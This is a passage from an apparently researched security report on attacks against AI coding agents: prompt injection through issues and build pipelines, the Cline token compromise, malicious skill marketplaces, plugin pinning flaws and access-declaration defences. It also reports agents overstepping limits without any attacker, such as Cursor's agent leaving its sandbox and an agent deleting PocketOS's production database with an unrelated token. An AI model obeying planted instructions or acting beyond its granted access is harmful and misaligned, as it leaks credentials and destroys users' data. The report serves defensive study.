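| Codex | Reading and sending local files | No repair; OpenAI said it was working on one |
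| VS Code | Reading and sending local files | No repair; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Reading and sending local files | Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted one from Noma Security a day later; it had not announced a repair |

Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because the user has to trust the project folder first. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that a project is unusable in these tools until the user trusts it, so "that prompt provides zero protection to the user". He exaggerates, since some people will stop at the prompt when a project looks suspicious. But a user who trusts a folder in order to work on its code probably hasn't considered that this could expose every other file on the disk. Cornelißen notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly advertising, but he finds the technical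 details well documented. Neither he nor Zorz mentions a victim.

### Why rules about files fall short

In most of these cases, the agent had access to the data for a legitimate reason. A developer connects an agent to GitHub so that it can work on private code. The Codespaces token lets the developer save changes. Microsoft recommends its Azure DevOps server for questions such as which pull requests are waiting for the user's review, and an agent has to search the user's projects to answer them.

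A read rule limits which files or repositories an agent can read, whatever its purpose in reading them. In Invariant's demonstration, Claude fetched the private repositories with the same kind of request it would have made for the owner, so a rule blocking that request would have prevented the theft but also any of the owner's work that needed those repositories.

Rules on which files an agent may read still help protect data that the task doesn't require. Few agents need a server login key to investigate an error report. In Tenet's attack, the installed package rather than the agent would open the key file, so the developer would need a sandbox as well as deny rules. Even then, the cloud keys in environment variables would still be exposed.

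### Rules on where data may go

A rule on network destinations lets the agent read private data but limits where the agent can send it. The developer or an administrator lists the permitted addresses, and all the agent's traffic must pass through a separate program that blocks requests to any other address. Nobody has to decide in advance which files are secret or recognise a malicious instruction. The list can be short, since much routine work needs only the model's provider, a code host and a package registry.

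Such a list would have worked against RoguePilot and Tenet's false error reports, because both sent the data to a server that the attacker controlled. But in RoguePilot the editor made the final request, so limiting only the agent's shell commands would not have stopped the attack. Limits on a whole container or virtual machine are therefore more dependable.

Invariant's demonstration shows a weakness in lists of allowed domains. The data moved from a private repository to a public one without leaving GitHub, which a developer who uses GitHub has to allow. A useful rule would have to distinguish between places within one service, for example by letting the agent write to private repositories while requiring approval for anything public. A program that checks only the domain of an encrypted request cannot apply such a rule, but the MCP server could, because each request it handles specifies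 a repository.

Open-ended web research is also hard to combine with a short list of permitted destinations. An agent that may load any page can send data out in the address it requests, even without permission to upload files. A developer could do the research in a session with open web access but no private data, then write the code in a second session with private data but few permitted destinations. Notes carried over from the research could still contain planted instructions, but the second session could send data only to those destinations.

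Destination rules, like other network limits, don't protect local files from deletion. They may not protect online files either, since an agent that can write to a repository could damage it through an address that any sensible allowlist would include.

### Narrower credentials

An agent can leak only what its credentials let it reach. If the token in Invariant's demonstration had covered only the public repository, GitHub would have refused any request for private data that the planted issue led the agent to make. The service that holds the data applies this kind of limit to every request made with the token, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent or the developer's computer. It can also prevent deletion if the token lacks write access.

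Fixed token permissions are inconvenient, and Invariant Labs argues that they are often too rigid. It recommends a rule that adapts to the session, which its own product can enforce. In its example, the rule compares each request with earlier ones in the session and blocks it if the repository or the owner differs, so an agent can open only one repository per session. Nobody needs to list the private repositories, and the agent may work in any one of them.

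This would have stopped Invariant's own attack, but it would also hinder a developer who needs to change a library and the program that uses it together. It would not have stopped RoguePilot, where the token and the planted issue belonged to the same repository. Confining the token to that repository didn't prevent a takeover, because the token still allowed changes there. Orca recommends giving tokens fewer permissions and shorter lifetimes. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token, though an automated attack may not need much.

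In Azure DevOps, administrators can choose which areas the agent may use, such as work items, repositories or wikis, according to *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, a British government department. An agent that only reviews code could do without wikis. But it may still have access to the repositories of every project the reviewer can open, so a credential for a single project would protect better against the attack that Manifold demonstrated.

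| Case | Rules on reading | Rules on destinations | Narrower credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Would block legitimate work too | Little, if they check only the domain | A token for the public repository would have stopped the theft |
| RoguePilot | Would help if they followed links to the real file | Would have stopped the upload if they covered the editor | A read-only token would have prevented the takeover |
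| False error reports | Protect files if a sandbox applies them, but not environment variables | Would have stopped uploads to the attacker's server | Would leave less to steal |
| Azure DevOps | Would block legitimate work too | Little if the data stays within Azure DevOps | Would keep other projects out of reach |
| Cursor's browser | Little once the agent has left the sandbox | Would help if set outside Cursor | Would leave less to steal |

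### What a declaration could have limited

A developer could have written some useful rules before any of these attacks, such as a ban on reading login keys or a list of permitted destinations. Rules for private data in an online account are harder to write because new repositories and projects keep appearing. A token that grants access to a few named repositories handles this better than a list of forbidden ones, because it can't reach a new repository until someone adds it.

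The person who writes an issue or an error report normally has no access to the user's settings, so a declaration is safer here than when an attacker supplies the whole project. But a command the agent runs may still edit the settings, and Cursor's agent left its sandbox without the attacker's help. A sandbox limits such an attack only if the agent can't switch it off, or if leaving it requires an approval that the user will read carefully.

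Requests through an MCP server, downloads by the editor and pages in a built-in browser can all bypass limits on the agent's shell. A developer who adds one of these features needs to check whether the existing access declaration covers it. Permissions on the online account avoid much of this problem, but they protect only what the account holds, not files on the laptop.

If a task requires an agent to read private data and also post publicly, none of these limits can distinguish proper use from theft. For example, an agent that maintains both an open-source project and a private one may have to read the private code and then post a public reply. The remaining safeguard is for a person to read what the agent is about to publish. This is more likely to work if the agent asks for approval only before making something public, and shows the full text.

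## Agents running unattended in build pipelines

In a build pipeline, usually no one reads an agent's output before it goes public. On GitHub, pipelines run on GitHub Actions. A project's owner writes a workflow, a file that lists the jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue, a pull request or a set time each night. GitHub then carries out the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

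A runner may hold secrets as well as the project's code. Microsoft lists the access token that GitHub creates for the run, cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages. An attacker who steals a publishing token can send altered software to everyone who installs the project.

Maintainers put agents in pipelines because issues and pull requests arrive faster than they can read them. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) lists sorting and labelling issues, summarising long threads, suggesting fixes and drafting release notes among the common uses. The agents' makers supply ready-made components, called actions, for this work. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's action for Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 to Google's for Gemini CLI.

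A case belongs in this class if strangers can submit text that the agent reads and nobody approves the agent's actions. A maintainer could approve each run before it starts, but Isbarov and colleagues treat that as a different way of working, because refusing a run means going without the agent's work, and approving it brings back the risk.

By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions run only for people with permission to change the project's code. But most issues in a public project come from people without that permission, so an owner who wants an agent to sort them has to turn the restriction off.

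### The Cline release of February 2026

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, added a workflow in which Claude sorted every new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it.

The workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write part of the agent's instructions. The security researcher Adnan Khan tried this in a copy of the project, and Claude ran his code in every attempt (*Clinejection*, 2026).

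Cline had given the job a GitHub token that could edit issues but not change code, and had kept publishing tokens out of the job. But the job shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with the workflow that released a test version each night. Code running in the sorting job could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow, which held publishing tokens, would then load them.

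Cline's tokens for publishing nightly test versions could also publish finished releases. The VS Code marketplace and Open VSX tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both kinds of release. On npm, the token covered a single package, which Cline also used for both.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. Npm's management page showed no active tokens, so Cline concluded that the exposed one was gone.

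The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline on npm and Open VSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that all earlier tokens had been revoked.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change besides the version number was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the token. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though one person or automated system can account for several. Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

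Cline describes the added software as benign. In The Hacker News, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs also rates the impact as low, partly because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. That rating is fair for what happened, but as with the Amazon Q release, the intruder could have shipped something far worse.

### How sure the agent's part is

The theft of the token is not well documented, unlike the unauthorised release. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done through the sorting agent but includes no logs of anyone doing it. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a cache attack tool he had published. He could not tell whether the intruder had come in through the agent.

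*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes further and says that a bug hunter found Khan's public test before Khan disclosed the flaw, and used it against Cline. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The agent is still the most likely way in, because that route was open when the attack happened and Khan had shown that its first step worked. The case therefore counts as an attack on real users in which prompt injection was probable but not proven.

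### Three makers and three bounties

In spring 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University showed that the same kind of attack worked against pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how text in pull request titles, issues and comments led the agents to reveal credentials. The stolen data appeared on GitHub itself, for example in a comment or a public log, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive it.

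Two of the three agents started automatically. The third, Copilot, started only after a person assigned the attacker's issue to it, but that person did not approve the steps that followed.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them:

| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and removed one tool from the agent |
| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
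| GitHub | $500 | Called it a known limitation of the design |

Google's fix is only advisory, while Anthropic's is enforced but narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent still had more tools than it needed to review code for security problems.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many projects use a fixed version of an action, and their owners rely on such notices to learn that they should update. By contrast, a public advisory appeared within two days of Cline's bad release; GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces it.

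### When the makers' own settings were unsafe

RyotaK (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026) found the setting that exposed Cline in an example workflow that Anthropic supplied for sorting issues, and many projects had taken it from there. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as the right to edit issues.

RyotaK showed that even this right was enough for an attack. An attacker who obtained it could edit an issue after a trusted person wrote it and before a second, more powerful agent read it, so the second agent would treat the attacker's words as the trusted person's. The attacker could also delete issues.

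RyotaK found a separate flaw in how Anthropic's action checked who had started it. The check accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic ran the action in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed its code there and reached every project that depended on it. Anthropic fixed this flaw four days after the report in January 2026 and dealt with the others over the following months. It paid him $3,800 and a $1,000 bonus, far more than Guan received. RyotaK says that attackers exploited variants of the unsafe settings before he published in June, but he doesn't say how many victims there were besides Cline.

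Microsoft found another gap in Claude Code's action and described it in June. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could still read them. Anthropic blocked this access on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

Three months later, at the Black Hat security conference, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that he used the default configurations, so the companies could not blame careless users. In each product, one component marked something as safe, and another relied on that mark for a more dangerous purpose. For example, OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder. An attacker could get the first run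 to write an instruction file, which the second run, with more rights, then followed.

All of these attacks were demonstrations. OpenAI split the two runs into isolated jobs. Google gave its flaw the highest severity score and changed which folders and settings Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned a CVE, which it had not done in the spring.

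Research on these attacks has continued since the repairs. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a route, much like the one at Cline, from the agent that labels Codex's issues towards the release of Codex itself.

### What counts of risky workflows measure

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) report the largest count, in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They built a program that reads workflow files and traces whether a stranger's text can reach an agent's prompt, or pass through the agent's answer into a later script. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and they judged 496 of these exploitable, or fewer than four per hundred workflows.

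In the same study, only 21 of 1,033 actions in GitHub's marketplace and similar listings had a setting that controls who may start them. That figure needs careful reading, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model and most of the rest only produced text. The lack of such a setting is more worrying in the 160 that could act as agents, though an owner can also restrict access in the workflow itself.

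A count like this shows how many projects have left a route open, but not whether anyone used it, whether the model would have followed the attacker's instructions, or whether the runner held anything worth stealing. The maintainers' responses don't settle these questions either. Wang and colleagues reported 187 flaws, and 26 maintainers replied. They accepted or fixed 24 cases, which suggests that the flaws were real, but the maintainers who didn't reply may have disagreed, abandoned the project or never seen the message.

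Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attacks against agents from four providers in temporary GitHub repositories. At least one serious attack worked against each. However, they had changed the Gemini workflow to let outsiders' pull requests reach its secrets, so the Gemini result does not describe Google's usual set-up.

They also compared results from a real pipeline with those from three simulators used to test agents. Of 69 attacks, 14 worked in the real pipeline. One simulator missed ten of those and the other two missed all 14, because none reproduced the credentials that a real runner stores. The researchers deliberately included attacks that they expected the sandbox or network limits to stop, so the 55 failures don't measure how safe pipelines are. They do show that the same planted text can be harmless or serious depending on the system around the model.

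Counting suspicious text would not measure theft either. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), the first survey of hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub, found that it came mainly from projects steering their own agents. Microsoft did see seemingly hostile attempts in public repositories. In one, an issue disguised as a feature request led an agent to propose adding malicious code to a documentation site. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the issue's author was testing what worked.

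Cline therefore remains the only named case here in which an intruder probably reached users through a pipeline agent. Criminals do want pipeline secrets, but they have easier ways to get them than manipulating an agent. In November 2026, Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* described attackers who did this by using compromised GitHub accounts to spread a program that steals such secrets.

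### Token permissions and secret scoping

Build pipelines already enforced access declarations before people ran agents in them. Repository owners can declare in a workflow file what its GitHub token may do, such as read code or edit issues, and GitHub's servers block everything else. Owners can also give each secret only to the jobs that need it.

Access declarations are easier to write for a pipeline than for a laptop, because a pipeline job is narrow and known in advance. An agent that labels issues only has to read the issue and choose a label, so it doesn't need a shell or a publishing token.

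A stranger usually cannot change the declaration, because the pipeline uses the workflow file from the project's main branch. Instruction files are less well protected. Isbarov and colleagues found that a pull request could include its own instruction file, which the agent obeyed while reviewing that pull request. The file could not widen the token's permissions, but it could make the agent misuse them or approve bad code.

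At Cline, the token permissions prevented the sorting job from changing the source code, and Cline found no unauthorised changes to it. The attack instead used the cache, which the permissions did not restrict. Khan recommends that workflows with publishing tokens never load cached files, and Cline has since stopped loading them in those workflows.

A permission list can also understate what a job can do. The standard workflow for Claude Code gave the job's token read access to the code. But it also let the job prove its identity to Anthropic's server, which then issued a second token that could change code and workflows. An owner who read only the line about code would have thought the agent couldn't change it.

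GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature runs agents in pipelines. Levi (2026), in *GitLost*, demonstrated that an issue in an organisation's public repository could make the agent reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. According to Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, the workflow could read every repository in the organisation. As in Invariant Labs' demonstration, a token for the public repository alone would have stopped the leak. Here the restriction would also have barely limited the agent's usefulness, because an agent answering public issues seldom has a good reason to read private code.

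Some access is hard to remove. The agent program needs a key for its model, and an agent that answers strangers has to publish something, which gives stolen data a way out. The program can keep the key away from the model's tools, as Anthropic has tried to do. An owner can also give each workflow its own key, which makes a theft easier to notice and a stolen key less disruptive to replace.

A safer design splits the work between two jobs. The first runs the agent without secrets or permission to change anything, and the second, an ordinary script, applies the result. If the script accepts only labels from a fixed list, the worst a planted instruction can do through the script is attach the wrong label. Wang and colleagues warn that the split fails when the script applies whatever the agent returns without checking it.

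| Case | Token permissions | Secret scoping |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Protected the source code but not the cache | A separate publisher and package for nightly versions would have kept finished releases out of reach |
| Guan's attacks on three agents | Would limit what a stolen GitHub token could do | Would leave less to steal, but not protect the model key |
| Anthropic's example workflow | A read-only token would have prevented edits to issues, but also labelling | Would not stop the misuse of edited issues |
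| Agentic Workflows | A token for the public repository would have stopped the leak | Little, because the agent leaked code and not a stored secret |
| Malicious change to a documentation site | Without the right to open pull requests, the agent could not have proposed it | None |

Cline also required a maintainer to approve each finished release in the pipeline, but the intruder avoided this check by publishing straight to npm with the stolen token. Cline now publishes to npm only from its pipeline, using short-lived credentials that npm accepts from that workflow. In The Hacker News, Plate advises projects that adopt this method to disable the older kind of token as well, because otherwise a stolen one would still work. Code that gets into the release job could still publish while the job runs, so the job also has to keep out files that an agent's job could have changed.

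## Malicious skills, plugins and tool servers

In the fourth threat class, a user installs a skill, plugin or MCP server, and its text or code then acts against them. The user installs the add-on on purpose, so the attacker doesn't have to slip anything into a project or an issue. The user also expects the add-on to need some access.

### What an add-on contains

A skill is a folder, and the only file it must contain is SKILL.md. This file's header gives the skill's name and a short description, and the rest is instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and further documents. Li and colleagues describe an agent loading a skill in stages. At start-up, the agent program adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's standing instructions. If a request seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's instructions, and it opens the other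 documents only when the instructions refer to them. The model can also run the skill's scripts, but it normally sees only their output.

Hostile text in a skill's description can reach the model even if the user never uses the skill, and a hostile script can cause harm without the model reading any of it.

An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs its own code to do the work. A local server often has the user's access rights. A remote server runs on its operator's computer, where the user's limits don't apply. A plugin can install several skills and servers at once.

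### Steering the model or going around it

The credential-stealing skill that Google described in May 2026 worked by giving the model instructions. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found that it presented the theft as maintenance and told the agent to collect API keys, access tokens and configuration files and send them to an outside address without telling the user. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal probably missed it for nearly two months because they mostly look for known malicious code, and the skill was plain instructions. Google's own tool caught it by having a language model read the text.

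In December 2025, the security team Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that bypassed the model. According to Li and colleagues, the skill was presented as a tool for making GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts the user's files for ransom, and returned harmless output to the agent. For a user without a backup, this is much the same as having the files deleted.

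A model's refusal or a deny rule might have stopped Google's sample, but only a sandbox or a similar limit could contain Cato's script.

Some thefts involve both the add-on's code and the agent. Suppose a developer installs an MCP server that sends email, and the server's author later adds a line that sends them a copy of every message. The server's code steals the data, but the agent supplies it by using the right tool for a legitimate request. Rules on which files the server may read would not help, because it never opens a file it shouldn't. A list of permitted network addresses might not help either, because the copy could leave through the same mail provider as the original.

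### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the intruder at Cline installed on users' computers. In early 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish there.

The security company Koi began checking the marketplace in late January and on 1 February disclosed a campaign it called ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by another security company, Antiy, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

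The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. One malicious skill reached the top of its category. The skills installed programs that stole API keys, login keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on macOS and Windows. This was an attack on real users, but neither the counts of published skills nor the inflated download counts show how many people lost anything.

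Marketplaces responded by scanning what they offered. By March, ClawHub was using VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). By the end of May, it ran three scanners on each skill, and a language model weighed their results and gave the skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub's operators had also proposed signing approved skills but had not yet implemented this.

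Scanning at one marketplace didn't end such campaigns. Throughout July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, collected credentials from developers' computers and build pipelines. Li and colleagues report more than 1.7 million installations, but they also say the campaign used inflated popularity, so the number of people affected may be much lower. The platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of being told. But installing a skill copies a folder to the user's computer, and the standard gives marketplaces no way to recall the copies.

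### Plugin4Shell and the limits of review

A review protects users only if they run the reviewed code. Many marketplaces list plugins whose code stays in the author's own repository, where it can change at any time. The usual safeguard is pinning, in which the marketplace records the identifier of the version it reviewed and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to hold. The new code would run with the user's rights. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a small fix in which the agent compares its download with the pin and stops if they differ.

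AIR told the four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic repaired it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI repaired it in version 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed the repair on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No repair reported |
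| Gemini CLI | Google declined to repair it because it is retiring the product |

None of the four had published an advisory by mid-September, and Anthropic's release notes for the repaired version didn't mention the flaw.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything once a plugin is installed. The attacker must first gain control of the repository behind a plugin that people use. This is a modest obstacle. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have claimed, and reserved the account names themselves to prevent it. AIR had earlier reported 925 skills hijacked in a similar way, which makes it hard to accept its description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and says its customers were not affected.

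Even a working pin covers only the add-on's own files. In June 2026, AIR's researchers published a skill that told agents to consult a documentation page the researchers controlled. Li and colleagues report that the skill passed every scanner because its files were harmless. The researchers then changed the page, which would not have altered a pinned version of the skill, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

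### Why counts of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from under 0.2% to almost 50%. The lowest comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Koc and colleagues released ClawHub's verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May, and Holzbauer and colleagues collected scanner results from several marketplaces.

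| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Confirmed malicious skills | 157 of 98,380 (0.2 percent) |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub verdict "malicious" | 206 of 67,453 (0.3 percent) |
| Koi, cited by Koc and colleagues | Malicious skills during the ClawHub campaign | 341 of 2,857 (12 percent) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills on skills.sh flagged by at least one scanner | 12,004 of 62,219 (19 percent) |
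| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub verdict "suspicious" | 25,504 of 67,453 (38 percent) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills that ClawHub reported as suspicious in March | 47 percent |

Much of the difference comes from what the labels mean. On ClawHub, "suspicious" means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label controls a television device and comes from a known OpenClaw developer, who had not fully disclosed that it also accepts commands through a chat service. *After the Party* (2026) found that a scanner based on a language model had labelled 22,862 ClawHub listings suspicious and one malicious. Reporting both labels together as "flagged", and then reading "flagged" as "malicious", would raise the count of malicious listings from one to almost 23,000.

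The word "malicious" is also imprecise. ClawHub applied it to a browser tool that openly helps agents get past websites' bot checks, which may harm the websites but doesn't attack the person who installs it. Google found a skill that taught agents to steal Windows credentials. It carried a notice limiting it to authorised use, and a company testing its own security might want such a skill. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) therefore separates openly offensive tools from the 82 skills it found that hide their purpose. It still recommends flagging the open ones, because a harmless-looking skill could tell an agent to download one.

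False positives inflate the counts further. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At those rates, in a marketplace of 10,000 skills where 30 are malicious, roughly the share in ClawHub's verdicts, the scanner would catch 27 malicious skills and flag about 5,500 harmless ones. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, since Holzbauer and colleagues found that the same scanner flagged only 14 to 17 percent of skills on two real marketplaces. But even 14 percent would be 1,400 flagged skills, nearly all harmless.

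Scanners that wrongly flag fewer harmless skills also miss more malicious ones. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal wrongly flagged four harmless skills but caught 22 percent of the malicious ones. It caught 88 percent of the 703 malicious skills that came from real marketplaces. Its engines may be better at detecting malware that has already circulated than new attacks. The ClawHub data fits this explanation, since VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the skills with a malicious verdict, while a scanner that checks instructions and declared capabilities flagged 7 percent. It's also possible that skills that attack through instructions alone are common but rarely get a malicious verdict because they are harder to recognise.

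The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

They then compared each of 2,887 flagged skills with the project it came from. A skill that runs commands on servers, for example, looks dangerous on its own but ordinary in a server management project. After this comparison, only 15 skills (0.5 percent) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but it isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The sample left out ClawHub, where the February campaign took place, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project. An attacker could also get a malicious skill past this check by writing a project to match it.

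Duplicates affect the totals as well. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 skills from four sources, but only 238,180 were distinct. A study that doesn't remove copies can count one malicious skill many times, and attackers often republish theirs under new names. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand. That total is too high as a count of different attacks because it includes republished copies. It also leaves out some malicious listings, because the researchers hadn't had time to check everything their tools flagged.

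The confirmed counts are the better guide to how common malicious skills are, but they should be read as minimums, and they depend on the date. Koi's 12 percent was measured in a young marketplace during a campaign. ClawHub's 0.3 percent covers the skills still public four months later, when the marketplace was more than twenty times as large. Neither figure is a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people choose.

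### What authors would declare

An add-on's author knows best what access it needs, so the author is the natural person to write its access declaration, but the author may also be the attacker. The declaration is therefore useful only if the host, the agent program that loads the add-on, enforces it. Most hosts don't enforce the allowed-tools field.

An honest author of a skill that converts images would declare that it reads and writes images in the project folder and doesn't use the network. Enforcing these limits changes nothing at first, because the skill already stays within them. But if an attacker takes over the author's repository, or the skill reads a document with planted instructions, enforcement prevents the skill from opening a login key or contacting an attacker's server.

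Access declarations work only if an update can't widen them without the user noticing. Li and colleagues note that users approve a skill once and that later versions inherit the approval. They suggest tying approval to a particular version, but admit that asking again at every update would be tiresome. A host could instead ask only when a new version requests more access. Most updates would then need no prompt, and a converter's sudden request for network access would stand out.

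A careless author might declare too little access, or far more than the skill needs. If the declaration is too narrow, enforcement breaks the skill, and the author finds out and corrects it. The television skill on ClawHub, for example, could not have opened its chat connection until its developer declared it. An overly broad declaration breaks nothing, so nobody is forced to fix it, and the host gains little except a written request that a reviewer can question.

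A hostile author can declare little access and try to use more. This works today in hosts that ignore the declaration, but a host that enforced it would block the extra access. On such a host, Cato's GIF maker would have had to request permission to download programs and to change files throughout the user's folders, both strange requests for an image tool. Users approve most permission requests, so declarations may protect more people if a marketplace checks them before publication.

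An attacker's best way around access declarations is to give the malicious skill a stated purpose that justifies the access the attack needs. A skill for deploying software, for example, plausibly needs cloud credentials and network access. An honest version and a malicious one could carry the same declaration, so the host could not tell them apart.

| Author | Likely declaration | What an enforcing host gains | What remains possible |
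|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | What the add-on needs | Limits the harm if an attacker takes over the add-on or plants text in what it reads | Misuse of the declared access |
| Careless, too narrow | Less than it needs | Exposes undeclared access, because the add-on fails | Users may switch enforcement off to make it work |
| Careless, too broad | Much more than it needs | A request that a reviewer can question | Nearly the same harm as with no declaration |
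| Hostile, narrow | Only the advertised purpose | Blocks the hidden access | Misuse of the declared access |
| Hostile, broad | A purpose that fits the theft | Little, unless someone refuses the request | Theft within the declared access |

As with a project's settings, an author's declaration should only narrow what the user already allows, never widen it.

A host can enforce a local MCP server's access declaration by starting the server in a container with only the folders and network addresses it declared. It can sandbox a skill's script in the same way. A skill's instructions are harder to confine because they stay in the conversation once the model has read them and can influence actions that seem to belong to another task. To confine them, the host would have to run the skill in a separate session with fewer tools, as Docker's agent can do, and treat the answer as untrusted.

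None of this would catch the mail server that copies its author on every message, because its declaration would truthfully list access to the messages and the mail provider. A developer can give such a server an account that holds only unimportant mail. Otherwise, protection depends on someone reading the server's code and on the agent installing the version that person read.

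## Deletion and leakage with no attacker

Coding agents have also deleted and exposed files when nobody attacked them. These accidents fall outside the five threat classes, but they are easy to confuse with attacks because a mistaken agent can run the same command as a manipulated one. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, including cases where a model deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live production database. Anthropic attributes each incident to the model being overeager, meaning that it went further than the user intended.

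### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. Crane, the founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything.

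Crane believed that the recent backups had been deleted too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped its customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane and Railway's chief executive both told Leib, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), that the recovery took about 30 minutes once the chief executive became involved.

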